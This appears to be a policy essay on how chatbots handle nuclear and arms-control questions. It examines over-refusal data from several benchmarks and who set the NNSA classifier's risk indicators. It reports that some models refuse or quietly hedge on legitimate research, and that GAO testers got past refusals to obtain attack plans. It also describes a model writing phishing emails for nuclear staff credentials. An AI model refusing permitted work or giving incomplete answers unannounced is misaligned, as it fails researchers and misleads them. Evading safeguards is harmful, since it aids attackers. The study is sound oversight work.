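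Much other arms control work is far from anything models refuse. A model can compare two treaty drafts or summarize the history of a negotiation without using any weapons physics.

### IAEA safeguards: does the material add up?

States tell the IAEA how much nuclear material their plants hold, and inspectors measure some of it. The figures rarely match exactly, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. A safeguards analyst has to decide whether a gap is ordinary error or a sign that someone has removed material. A model could write the statistical code, look for a pattern in years of small gaps and work out which measurement adds the most uncertainty. A dishonest plant operator could use the same analysis to learn how much he could take without raising an alarm.

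Analysts also compare the design of a plant with its declared purpose. A model could check whether the floor space and power supply fit the declared output, or identify a room that no declared activity explains. The same analysis could help someone hide such a room.

The IAEA's staff could rarely paste a state's records into a commercial chatbot, because the agency has to keep those records confidential. They would more likely ask about general methods or make up a plant as an example. This removes the details that make an analyst's purpose obvious, such as the name of a site that inspectors already visit. A made-up plant with a hidden room can easily look like a plan for a real one.

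### Open-source analysis: what is that building for?

Open-source analysts often start with a satellite image of something new, such as a large building near a known nuclear site. A model could list civilian and military explanations for the building and suggest which later images would help tell them apart. The same answer could show someone planning a secret plant which features might give it away.

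Trade records raise a similar problem. Many goods that governments control for their nuclear uses also have ordinary industrial uses, so a single shipment proves little. A model could translate the shipping documents, match the goods to export control lists and trace the companies involved. A buyer for a weapons programme could use the same help to find suppliers who attract less attention.

Official reports are the easiest case. An analyst might ask a model to collect a country's enriched uranium figures from several years of IAEA reports in one table. The figures are already public, and the work is mostly tedious.

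Some AI safety tests treat this kind of research as a risk in itself. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in English and Korean, has a category for sensitive military or infrastructure information. It checks whether a model treats such requests as harmless encyclopedia questions. The concern is that a model may have memorized accidentally exposed documents. But a model trained to refuse all such questions would also refuse open-source analysts, who look up details about military sites every day.

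### Four questions about an enrichment programme

Imagine a researcher at a small institute who is studying a country's uranium enrichment programme. She asks a chatbot four questions:

1. Why does the country say it needs to enrich uranium, and which agreements limit it?
2. How has its reported stockpile of enriched uranium changed over the past five years?
3. How long would its main plant need to produce enough material for one weapon?
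4. Which changes to the plant would shorten that time most, and which of them would inspectors be likely to miss?

The table illustrates what each layer of the refusal boundary could plausibly do. It does not record how any model behaves.

| Question | Written policy | Model's training | Classifier | Action on the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and agreements | Allows it | Answers | Labels it benign | None |
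| 2. Stockpile figures | Allows it | Answers | Probably labels it benign, but could flag it if the country is in the news | None, once a summary shows the context |
| 3. Time to a weapon's worth of material | Allows it for research | Answers, repeats published estimates only, or declines | Could go either way | Probably none after one flag |
| 4. Changes that inspectors might miss | Allows it for research on inspections, forbids it for evading them | Probably declines or stays very general | Probably labels it concerning | Staff might read the conversation, and could warn her or restrict her access |

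The second row is based on a real problem, since Anthropic's classifier flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East.

Refusing the third question would probably achieve little. Newspapers print such estimates whenever a country's enrichment programme is in dispute, and a government that runs the plant can work out the answer itself. The researcher, however, would lose the chance to see how the estimate changes with different assumptions, which newspapers leave out.

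Her fourth question fits the written policy, but it is the one the other layers are most likely to stop. She would probably get a more useful answer by asking which signs of a change inspectors look for, but she would have to know that the wording was the problem.

A reviewer could also see her four questions as an attempt to get around the protections, because a malicious user might likewise start with harmless questions and become more specific.

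### Models rarely refuse questions about nuclear policy

The best evidence on her first question comes from the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark (NDM Bench). Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, released it on 3 December 2026 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents it as a way to study how models might influence nuclear decision-makers. The team also counted refusals, though they were not its main interest.

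For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. In 76 of them, the question is how far to escalate a crisis. Another 25 each cover arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. The team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences about factors such as threats to that country's survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. It then gave every prompt to eight models five times and collected 380,560 answers. Each time, the model had to give a short reason and choose from a fixed list of actions.

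The models refused six times, or about once in 63,000 answers. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, refused five times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never refused.

The only refusal outside the crisis scenarios was about arms control. GLM refused to answer whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests, citing "sensitive national security matters". This was clearly a mistake, since diplomats have discussed test bans in public for decades. GLM answered almost every similar question.

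The result is much weaker evidence about the researcher's later questions. The arms control scenarios are about whether a country should cooperate with an agreement, not how to check that other countries are obeying it. The team also told every model that it was an adviser on nuclear decisions, which gave the models a legitimate reason to answer. And the models were no longer the newest, since this version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025.

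The multiple-choice format may also have kept refusals down. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, first with the answer options and then without them. The models refused a substantial share of the questions without options but almost never refused when the options were included, even on questions they had refused most of the time without them.

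They also looked inside the models for the cause. Llama-3.1-8B processes text through a series of 32 layers. When the question was open, the signal for a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. When the question was multiple choice, the model chose a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal never developed. When the researchers disabled ten of the components that pick the letter, the probability of a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, although the effect was weaker in the second model.

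This problem probably affected NDM Bench less. Epifantsev and colleagues made their models give a letter immediately, while the models in NDM Bench wrote out their reasons first, which gave them more opportunity to refuse. A study described by King's College London also suggests that models will discuss nuclear strategy at length: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Analysts who ask about strategy or policy can therefore expect an answer nearly every time.

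The answers analysts get may not be reliable. In NDM Bench, GLM advised against cooperation in 72 percent of its arms control answers, compared with 44 percent for GPT-5.2. All five answers to the same prompt agreed only 65 percent of the time for arms control and 43 percent of the time for crisis scenarios. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of their crisis answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

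The fixed options also left out much of what an arms control analyst would want to discuss, such as the conditions for cooperation, on which negotiators spend much of their time. When the team added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### Technical questions are harder to judge

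A few nuclear specialists have tried technical or risky requests themselves, but mainly to find out what the models would give away. In an early test, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *ChatGPT* found that the model it tested refused explicit requests for help with weapons of mass destruction but readily wrote fake emails asking nuclear facility employees for their access credentials. The model is now old, but the test shows that refusing requests based on whether they sound dangerous can block an analyst who asks openly about weapons and still help a thief who never mentions them.

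The historian Alex Wellerstein tested several chatbots in 2025 on the designs of well-known early nuclear weapons. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025), a blog that collected some of his results, they produced garbled versions, even though Wikipedia has generally accurate diagrams. A confident wrong answer can be worse for a historian or an arms control analyst than a refusal, because someone who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

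Published complaints from nuclear analysts about refusals are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that refusals are rare, because an analyst who is refused will usually rephrase the question and carry on.

Biologists have better data on a similar problem. Detecting or neutralizing a toxin requires close study of it, and so does using it as a weapon. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein design tasks, each written in three versions, for a total of 141 prompts. The versions differed only in their target, which was a harmless human protein in the first, one from a more dangerous organism in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism in the third.

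On identical prompts, the most permissive model refused 0.1 percent of the time and the strictest refused 94.6 percent. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's models than with the others, although this estimate is rough because the study included only four Anthropic models. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same policy code, so Weidener and colleagues think they came from the service around the model rather than the model's own reasoning. The researchers work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and had a reason to look for the problem because they had met such refusals in their own work, but their prompts and method are public.

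Weidener and colleagues scored models on how well they separated risky prompts from harmless ones, and models that refused more did not necessarily score better. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked only seventh for total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the risky prompts. Half of the 18 leading models also gave partial, hedged help with the riskiest prompts. An analyst who gets such an answer may not realize it is incomplete.

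*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models screen biological sequences for danger, a task closer to IAEA safeguards work. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76 percent of the toxins but only 7 percent of the harmless sequences, so a developer can be nearly as strict about real hazards and turn away far fewer legitimate users. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. But a person who screens for toxins most needs help with the toxins, and two of the three models usually refused to give it. A safeguards analyst could have the same experience when she asks a model whether a plant's design might hide something.

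Part of the difficulty is that ordinary and hazardous questions are alike. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) compared how models represent the two kinds internally and found that 43 percent of ordinary virology questions fell within the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous biology questions. After standard refusal training, the models also refused some of these ordinary questions. When the researchers trained the models to predict the answer while learning to refuse, the models answered these questions again, because they now based refusals on what the answer would contain. This approach would suit nuclear analysts well, because a good answer about inspecting a plant need not include instructions for evading inspection.

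These biology figures probably overstate how often Claude refuses nuclear questions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) attributes Claude 4 Opus's many refusals on biology to Anthropic's blocking classifiers, but the nuclear classifier apparently only labeled conversations, at least at first. For other developers, the biology results mainly show that an analyst's experience could depend heavily on which model she uses.

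Outside analysts could test whether models refuse their questions with fairly little effort. Without using any secret information, they could write a few hundred open questions from their own work and make several versions of each, as Weidener and colleagues did. If a model answered 300 such questions without a refusal, the analysts could be 95 percent confident that it refuses fewer than about 1 percent of similar ones. The test would not reveal silent flags, which only the developer can count.

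### How much does a refusal cost?

An experienced analyst may lose very little when a model refuses. She has textbooks and colleagues, and she can rephrase her question or try another company's model. Five of the eight models in NDM Bench are free to download, so her institute could run one on its own computers, where no developer's classifier would screen the conversation. As Wellerstein's results show, she would have to check an important answer against other sources anyway.

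But a government with a weapons programme has its own engineers and can download the same models, so a refusal may also hinder it very little. Refusals most affect people with few other sources, who may include a small group planning an attack but also many students and researchers.

This favours answering the questions in the example, since a small group could not use the answers and a government that already has an enrichment plant does not need them. The case for refusing is much stronger when someone asks for a specific technical step that might be holding up a weapons programme. Analysts rarely need that much detail to judge a treaty or interpret a satellite image.

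Refusals also affect some analysts more than others. A large institute may employ a nuclear engineer who can answer the third question in an afternoon. An institute with three staff may have nobody to ask, and a student in a poorer country may lack access to the journals that publish the methods. Developers could give vetted researchers special access, but small institutes and students in poorer countries would find it hardest to prove that they qualify.

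Switching models can be difficult. Four of the five downloadable models in NDM Bench come from Chinese developers, and some institutes that work on security may not allow their staff to use them. Refusals also matter more when a model works through a long task by itself. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop a whole chain of automated steps. If a model reading hundreds of trade records skips the ones that sound sensitive, the analyst could lose the most important evidence without noticing.

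Governments also need this kind of help. The 35 countries on the IAEA's Board of Governors can vote to report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Some of these countries have only a few officials who follow nuclear issues and cannot easily check a technical claim about an enrichment plant. If a chatbot will not help them, they have to rely on what larger countries tell them. One of those larger countries is the United States, whose nuclear weapons agency helped decide which questions look suspicious.

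## Does the NNSA already represent these analysts?

The NNSA employs people who do much the same work as arms control and IAEA safeguards analysts outside the agency. It could fairly argue that these employees already represent the outside analysts when it advises an AI company. But they can do so only if someone consults them, and the published accounts of the AI work mostly point to a different office.

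### The case for the agency

The work of the nonproliferation office's Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme would be familiar to any outside analyst. According to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the programme's staff and the laboratory scientists it pays develop tools and methods for the IAEA, which checks nuclear material in 190 countries. In 2027 they plan to test new safeguards technology on a uranium enrichment platform built for training, under the name Project Carousel. They are also helping the IAEA establish what remains of Iran's nuclear programme after the American attacks.

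The same programme also prepares for disarmament. It is refurbishing a facility at Pantex, the Texas plant where the NNSA assembles and dismantles warheads, for testing ways to monitor and verify warheads under a future treaty. It is also developing realistic equipment for training specialists. An outside analyst can propose a way to confirm that a container holds a warhead, but is unlikely to have a comparable place to test it.

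Some academics have a connection to this work too. The nonproliferation office's research programme funds four consortia that link universities with the laboratories.

These specialists know from their jobs why someone would ask how a state might cheat. A person who designs inspections has to ask which changes to an enrichment plant an inspector would miss, so she would recognise the question as legitimate when an outsider asked a chatbot. If people like her helped label the benign prompts for Anthropic's classifier, outside analysts have been better represented than they realise.

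Brandon Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, also rejects the idea that weapons work competes with nonproliferation. He told a House subcommittee in April that this view is too common and "could not be further from the truth". The budget only partly supports his claim. The table shows funding, in millions of dollars, for the main programmes in the account that pays for both nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

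| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and verification, including IAEA safeguards and warheads | 118 | 103 | 104 |
| Export controls and civil nuclear cooperation | 109 | 109 | 111 |
| Nonproliferation research | 778 | 809 | 819 |
| Securing nuclear and radioactive material | 492 | 525 | 391 |
| Removing and disposing of weapons-usable material | 328 | 328 | 266 |
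| Counterterrorism and counterproliferation | 507 | 498 | 651 |

The administration requested 4.6 percent less for the whole account in 2026 than Congress had provided in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress restored most of the difference, but funding for monitoring and verification still fell 13 percent. The first two rows make up the Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme. The NNSA has also changed how it reports this programme, so safeguards and disarmament verification now share a heading.

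The largest cuts requested for 2027 are elsewhere. The NNSA explains the cut to securing material by saying that Congress gave it more than it asked for in 2026 and that it will spend some of the extra money in 2027. Part of the cut to disposal comes from transferring a plutonium facility at Los Alamos to the weapons office, which will use it to help make pits, the plutonium cores of warheads.

The Congressional Research Service notes that senators asked about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff at a hearing in April 2026, but it gives no staff numbers. In an interview for *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'* (Salem, 2026), Williams said that the NNSA "has always been a production organization". He was contrasting production with the scientific work that kept old warheads reliable after the Cold War, not with nonproliferation. Still, an inspection specialist at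 the agency could understandably feel that she isn't its first priority.

The arms control programme still receives about $104 million a year, which pays for far more expertise in monitoring and verification than any small institute could afford. The agency has the right people, so the case that it already represents these analysts depends on whether those people had any part in the AI work.

### Which office did the AI work?

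The organisation chart that the NNSA (2026) published in September shows separate offices for nonproliferation, headed by Matthew Napoli, and counterterrorism, headed by Wendin Smith. Congress funds both from an account called "Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation", so a reader of the budget could easily credit the nonproliferation office with work that Smith's staff do.

Smith spoke for the agency when the tests of Claude became public in 2024, telling Axios that the NNSA's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That statement alone would be weak evidence of who did the work, since an agency may choose its spokesperson for many reasons.

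The Department of Energy's budget documents describe Nuclear Threat Science, a subprogramme of Smith's office, as "NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is altering the WMD threat landscape". Its main job is to understand and defeat nuclear devices. It draws on the laboratories that design American weapons, and holds secret exchanges with Britain and France.

In 2027 the subprogramme aims to extend its method for assessing how advances in AI could improve an adversary's nuclear capabilities. Smith's office also plans to develop and keep experts who can evaluate what frontier models know about nuclear and radiological matters. The NNSA sent Congress its request for this work in April 2026, two months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The agency evidently still meant to test some company's models, though the request does not name one.

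The office's budget would rise by 31 percent, but most of the increase has little to do with chatbots. It would also pay for emergency equipment, training, and faster methods of tracing nuclear material to its source.

The nonproliferation office also does other work on AI. Its arms control programme tries to keep American AI technology and advanced chips out of the hands of competitors and would-be proliferators. Its researchers train AI models to spot foreign weapons programmes. Neither job involves deciding what a commercial chatbot may tell the public.

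It is unclear whether nonproliferation staff helped write the risk indicators or label the benign prompts. Anthropic credits the red-teaming to "NNSA staff" and the indicators to the NNSA, without naming an office. FedScoop likewise reports that "the agency" checked the test results.

They could easily have taken part, because both offices pay scientists at the same laboratories. For Lawrence Livermore alone, the 2027 request includes $127 million for Smith's office, $105 million for nonproliferation research and $35 million for the arms control programme. Someone checking prompts there could have asked a safeguards specialist at the same laboratory for an opinion.

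But nothing published shows that anyone did, and Anthropic's list of example benign subjects is a small sign that they may not have. The list is nuclear energy, medicine and policy. A safeguards specialist would probably have wanted it to include inspection and verification, the legitimate subjects most likely to resemble concerning ones. Anthropic may have meant "policy" to cover them, or kept its description short.

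The counterterrorism office is a sensible lead for the concerning half of the list, because its scientists spend their careers working out what a hostile group or government could do with a piece of knowledge. Whoever leads on the benign half should know what honest people ask, which a specialist in improvised bombs has no particular reason to know.

### Who gets the blame for a mistake?

Even a well-informed official may have reasons to be too restrictive. Suppose she has to decide whether detailed questions about inspection methods should count as indicators. If she leaves them out and a government uses a chatbot to help hide a plant, investigators may trace the failure back to her. If she includes them, a researcher in Vienna may get a vaguer answer or be flagged without knowing it. The researcher won't complain to the NNSA, because she can't tell that its list was involved.

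Officials who handle nuclear secrets have also spent years under rules that can make it a crime to confirm one. They are probably just as reluctant to confirm secrets when they work on a list for an AI company.

The NNSA's defenders can reply that the agency does not run the service. Anthropic decides what happens after a flag, and it loses customers if Claude turns legitimate users away. Anthropic's published test also showed no false positives. This reply works well for students and reactor engineers, because there are enough of them for a company to notice. It is weaker for arms control and safeguards analysts, who are a tiny market. Anthropic would lose very little money by annoying all of them, and one headline about Claude helping a weapons programme would do it far more harm.

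The NNSA has its own reason not to block some nuclear questions. The administration wants to expand nuclear power and sell American reactors abroad, and the agency's arms control programme has been told to help. The programme has trained 27 American designers to plan reactors that are easy for the IAEA to inspect, and it deals directly with eight developers. If a filter kept getting in these companies' way, they would soon complain to people the agency has to listen to.

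That pressure would help some outside analysts, because a reactor designer and an IAEA safeguards analyst both need to know where inspectors should measure material. It would help less for someone studying secret enrichment or warhead verification, which reactor companies don't need to ask about.

The incentives argument therefore implies that the list will work tolerably well for common questions and be too broad for rare technical ones, but that the NNSA will not try to block everything nuclear. The published test had too few benign prompts to show whether the list turned out this way.

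### Analysts without a seat

No published account of the indicators mentions a foreign or non-governmental analyst. Nuclear Threat Science holds its secret exchanges with two foreign governments, both of which have nuclear weapons.

These analysts have no say in who works at the NNSA, but that may matter less than it sounds. For most technical work, knowing the subject is a better qualification than having been chosen to represent them. A question about measurement error in an enrichment plant is the same in Washington and Jakarta, so an NNSA specialist can recognise it as legitimate even if nobody in Jakarta appointed her.

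But she has resources that the analyst in Jakarta lacks. She can ask colleagues at the laboratories, and with a clearance she may be able to look up secret data. The Department of Energy also plans to train AI models on the "vast amounts of data" from its nonproliferation research. An NNSA specialist who rarely needs a commercial chatbot will rarely encounter its refusals, and may believe they do little harm. The small institute with no nuclear engineer sees them differently, and nobody at the agency is in its position.

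American policy can also make the agency's interests differ from those of people who verify treaties. Both want hidden enrichment plants to be found. But the NNSA's detection research aims to give the United States the ability to monitor foreign weapons programmes "irrespective of treaties or agreements", and part of it supports war planning and intelligence. Treaty verifiers need methods that both parties to a treaty accept and can use on each other, including on the United States.

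Outside analysts also study the NNSA itself, for example by assessing whether it can meet the legal target of 80 plutonium pits a year. If the agency treated detailed questions about pit production as concerning, it would be restricting research into its own performance.

The best reply is that the indicators are supposed to mark help with developing weapons, not inconvenient conclusions. A classifier can label a question about a plant's output without any information about whether the answer will embarrass Tehran or Washington. If the NNSA kept to this purpose, its policy preferences would have little effect on the list of indicators, and there is no public evidence that it did otherwise.

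Warhead verification is harder to separate in this way. To judge whether a method could identify an American warhead, an analyst has to ask what the method would reveal about it. The NNSA has a legitimate reason to be careful with that question, because the answer could involve real weapon designs. It also has a more self-interested reason, because American negotiators may want to hide from other governments which verification methods they consider weak. If a model refused to answer, an outside analyst could not tell which reason was behind the refusal.

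### The case of James Doyle

James Doyle's career suggests how hard it can be for someone inside the system to argue as an outsider would. Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years and belonged to its nonproliferation team. In February 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons", which criticised nuclear deterrence. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), an investigative news organisation, called it a detailed critique of policies that supported most of the laboratory's work.

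Doyle said the laboratory's secrecy reviewers approved his article before publication and then declared parts of it secret, according to the Associated Press' *Scientists urge rehiring of fired nuke lab worker* (2014). His article carried the usual statement that the views were his own. The laboratory docked his pay and withdrew his security clearance, according to *Los Alamos, Freedom of Speech, and Nuclear Disaster*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that took his side.

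He spent 18 months trying to get the ruling reversed and lost his job on 8 July 2014. The Center for Public Integrity's *Fired Los Alamos nuclear expert files appeal* reports that he then appealed to the Secretary of Energy, arguing that the department had abused its secrecy powers and retaliated against him for his opinions.

Los Alamos, however, said that Doyle left in a series of layoffs, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor. The Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals had already dismissed a whistleblower complaint from him. Still, the timing encouraged suspicion. The Daily Beast's *Senior DOE official wants probe into firing of Los Alamos dissident* noted that he lost his job shortly after reporters asked the department about the article. Both accounts could be partly true, because managers choose which employees to lay off.

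The NNSA's head at the time, Frank Klotz, asked the department's inspector general to find out whether the article or its views had contributed to Doyle's dismissal, as Physics Today's *Investigation launched to review Los Alamos scientist’s firing* (2014) reported. The director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals wrote to Doyle's lawyer that senior officials would not tolerate retaliation for scholarly work. Senator Edward Markey pressed for a quick conclusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sen. Markey to DoE*. It is unclear what the inspector general found, so retaliation can't be treated as established.

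The undisputed parts of the story are still relevant to the nuclear classifier. If Doyle's account of the review is right, trained officials at one laboratory read the same text twice and reached opposite conclusions. The stricter conclusion came after publication, when the journal's subscribers could already read the article. People with this training now help decide which chatbot conversations look suspicious, and there is no reason to think their judgements are more consistent there.

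Doyle also told the Center for Public Integrity that he could not discuss or even name the article because doing so might break his nondisclosure agreement with the laboratory. An NNSA specialist who thought the risk indicators were too broad could object inside the agency but would probably hesitate to tell a reporter, even though the indicators are not secret.

The case is limited evidence about AI models. It is one dispute from more than a decade ago, and a contractor ran the laboratory that employed Doyle. His article made a policy argument, and current models almost always discuss policy. The case is better evidence of how freely the agency's own analysts can speak on behalf of outsiders than of where the agency would draw a technical boundary.

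### The laboratories as customers

The weapons laboratories now depend on AI companies whose models the government also wants to test. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a report for Vox, describes how this began at Los Alamos. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of the company's o3 model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which were to be installed on the Venado supercomputer.

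By August scientists at the weapons laboratories could use the model for weapons research. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". (Vox's parent company has its own partnership with OpenAI, which the article discloses.)

For 30 years the agency was among the most important customers for the world's fastest computers, and manufacturers paid attention to what it wanted. But with AI, Williams told an industry conference, the government "can no longer set the pace — set the terms", FedScoop reported.

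The laboratories can offer developers data in return. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that they hold decades of scientific data and can produce more by simulation, while developers are running short of good training data. Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million to use the laboratories to build AI models with industry. A laboratory could therefore be testing the models of a developer that is also its supplier and research partner.

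This overlap already exists at Los Alamos. The NNSA (2025) says the laboratory had worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of OpenAI's models before Venado began running those models for national security work. The agency also lists protections against biological threats among the subjects scientists would study on Venado. There is no public evidence that Los Alamos has tested OpenAI's models for nuclear risk, so the conflict of interest remains a possibility for nuclear questions.

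If it did test them, the tie would be unlikely to change a scientific judgement. A weapons designer who knows that an answer about plutonium is correct will not think it wrong because OpenAI supplied the model. The tie could more easily affect how a laboratory responds to the results. A laboratory that relies on a model might give its developer more time to fix a problem, or agree not to disclose an awkward result. It might also test more strictly, because scientists who use a model for weapons work have a strong interest in knowing how it fails.

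The developer's side of the relationship may be more of a worry for outside analysts. A company that hopes to sell to the NNSA has little reason to argue when the agency wants to treat a technical subject as concerning. It might annoy an important customer by objecting, and the few hundred people inconvenienced if it agrees mostly won't know why. Commercial ties could make the refusal boundary too strict here as easily as they could make testers too lenient, which is the usual suspicion.

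They probably do not explain the existing classifier. The NNSA built it with Anthropic, whose models are not known to run on Venado. The NNSA office that leads on AI risk is also separate from the weapons office. Anthropic's cooperation did not protect the company when the government turned against it over military uses of Claude.

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos appears to have said whether the copy on Venado refuses as much as the public ChatGPT. It probably refuses less, because scientists could hardly use it for weapons research if it refused most questions about weapons. In that case, the laboratories' scientists, whom the NNSA relies on to judge nuclear risk, would have little experience with the refusals that outside analysts get.

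## Who outside the partnership can check the boundary?

An outsider checking the refusal boundary could look for three separate faults. A chatbot might give dangerous answers. It might refuse or flag people who have good reasons to ask. Or the officials and engineers who set the boundary might have done so unfairly, for example by never consulting the people it affects.

A developer can fix one of these faults and make another worse. If Claude refused every nuclear question, it would never give a dangerous answer to one, but it also couldn't answer a safeguards analyst's legitimate questions. A fair process doesn't guarantee a good boundary. The NNSA could consult many arms control institutes and still write a bad list of risk indicators, or it could have written an excellent one without consulting anyone.

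Each check also requires a different kind of access. To find dangerous nuclear answers, an overseer must compare the model's answers with secret facts. To find wrongful refusals, she needs only an ordinary account and a set of legitimate questions, plus the developer's records if she wants to count silent flags. To judge the process, she needs documents such as the agreement between the NNSA and Anthropic, drafts of the indicators, and records of which offices commented on them. Many of these documents are probably not secret, since the finished list of indicators isn't.

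Wrongful refusals are therefore the easiest of the three faults to look for, but the federal bodies known to have tested chatbots have focused on dangerous answers.

### A covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of one such test on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. GAO investigators tested four of the most used chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) in spring 2026 without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to an attack on the power grid. Neither scenario involved nuclear weapons or nuclear material.

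The investigators ran into protections on all four services, including refusals, deleted text and an account suspension. They got around these protections with common techniques, which GAO does not describe, and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

GAO called the plans largely viable, but they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or failed to account for physical barriers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also added material from outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not always separate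 these additions from ChatGPT's contributions.

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no comparison with people working without AI, so it could not say how much the chatbots had helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside its study's scope. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's website summary, where it writes that the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The "weeks or months" figure seems to be an estimate, not something GAO measured.

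GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the chatbots. It ran only one test per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. A single success shows that a chatbot's protections can fail, but not how often they do. Even if the four chatbots and both scenarios were equally difficult, four successes in four attempts would show with 95 percent confidence only that a determined tester succeeds more than about 47 percent of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

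All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify this replay. The requests also came from people posing as attackers, so the replay can't show whether the newer model still answers an engineer who wants to protect a power station.

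GAO also got some figures on refusals from its discussions with the companies, but they have the same limitation. One company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and told GAO that the chatbot had given benign answers to about a third, refused another third, and in other cases steered the user towards something less harmful. These figures show how the chatbot responded to people trying to misuse it. GAO would have needed a matching set of legitimate questions to find out how the chatbot responds to other users.

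SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, does not moderate all accounts the same way, and it told GAO that the paid American accounts in the test carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If the company is stricter with riskier accounts, a researcher in Jakarta with a free account could get more refusals than a researcher in Washington with a paid account who asks the same question.

### Could GAO repeat this for nuclear questions?

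GAO could send nuclear prompts to a chatbot as easily as it sent prompts about bombs, but it would find the answers much harder to judge. Plenty of experts outside government can say whether an ordinary explosive would work, but most of the people who can say whether a nuclear weapon would work are current or former employees of the NNSA's laboratories. GAO would have to ask for help from the agency whose work it was checking, or find retired weapons designers who still had clearances.

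GAO could more easily examine how the NNSA wrote the risk indicators. It regularly audits the agency, has a legal right to its records, and employs people cleared to read Restricted Data. It could ask which offices commented on the list, whether a safeguards specialist saw the benign prompts, and what happened to the work after February 2026. It could also recommend changes, as it usually does when it reviews an agency. The chatbot study contains no recommendations because it examined private companies' products, according to Kevin Walsh, who led the study with April Gamble.

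GAO usually waits for a request from Congress, and the recent requests concern misuse. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked GAO in March to examine how terrorists could use AI, including to produce propaganda and recruit followers. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the chatbot study as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. FedScoop expects her to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, and she has promised an early hearing on AI risks. She is also considering whether to require more rigorous safety tests.

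Hassan's hearing could easily lead companies to refuse more requests. A company that let a bomb plan through will have to explain itself to senators in public, but nobody has promised a hearing on chatbots that refuse to help arms control researchers. A senator who wanted to hold that hearing would need examples, and the people most affected may not know that anyone flagged them.

### Who has the power to look?

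Several other bodies could examine part of the boundary. The table describes what each could do, though most have done less than that.

| Body | Legal power | Access to secret material | What it publishes | Which check it can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Can subpoena agencies and companies | Yes, for members and cleared staff | Hearings, letters and some reports | All three |
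| GAO | Right to agency records; limited power over companies | Yes, for cleared staff | Most reports, without sensitive details | Dangerous answers, as in its 2026 study; also process and wrongful refusals |
| DOE inspector general | Right to department records; can subpoena documents from others | Yes | Many reports, some only as summaries | Mainly process |
| Bodies that review secrecy classification | Can review or release secrets within their remit | Yes | Some decisions and released documents | None directly, because the list is not secret |
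| CAISI | None over developers; relies on voluntary agreements | Yes, through government experts and facilities | Some evaluations | Dangerous answers |
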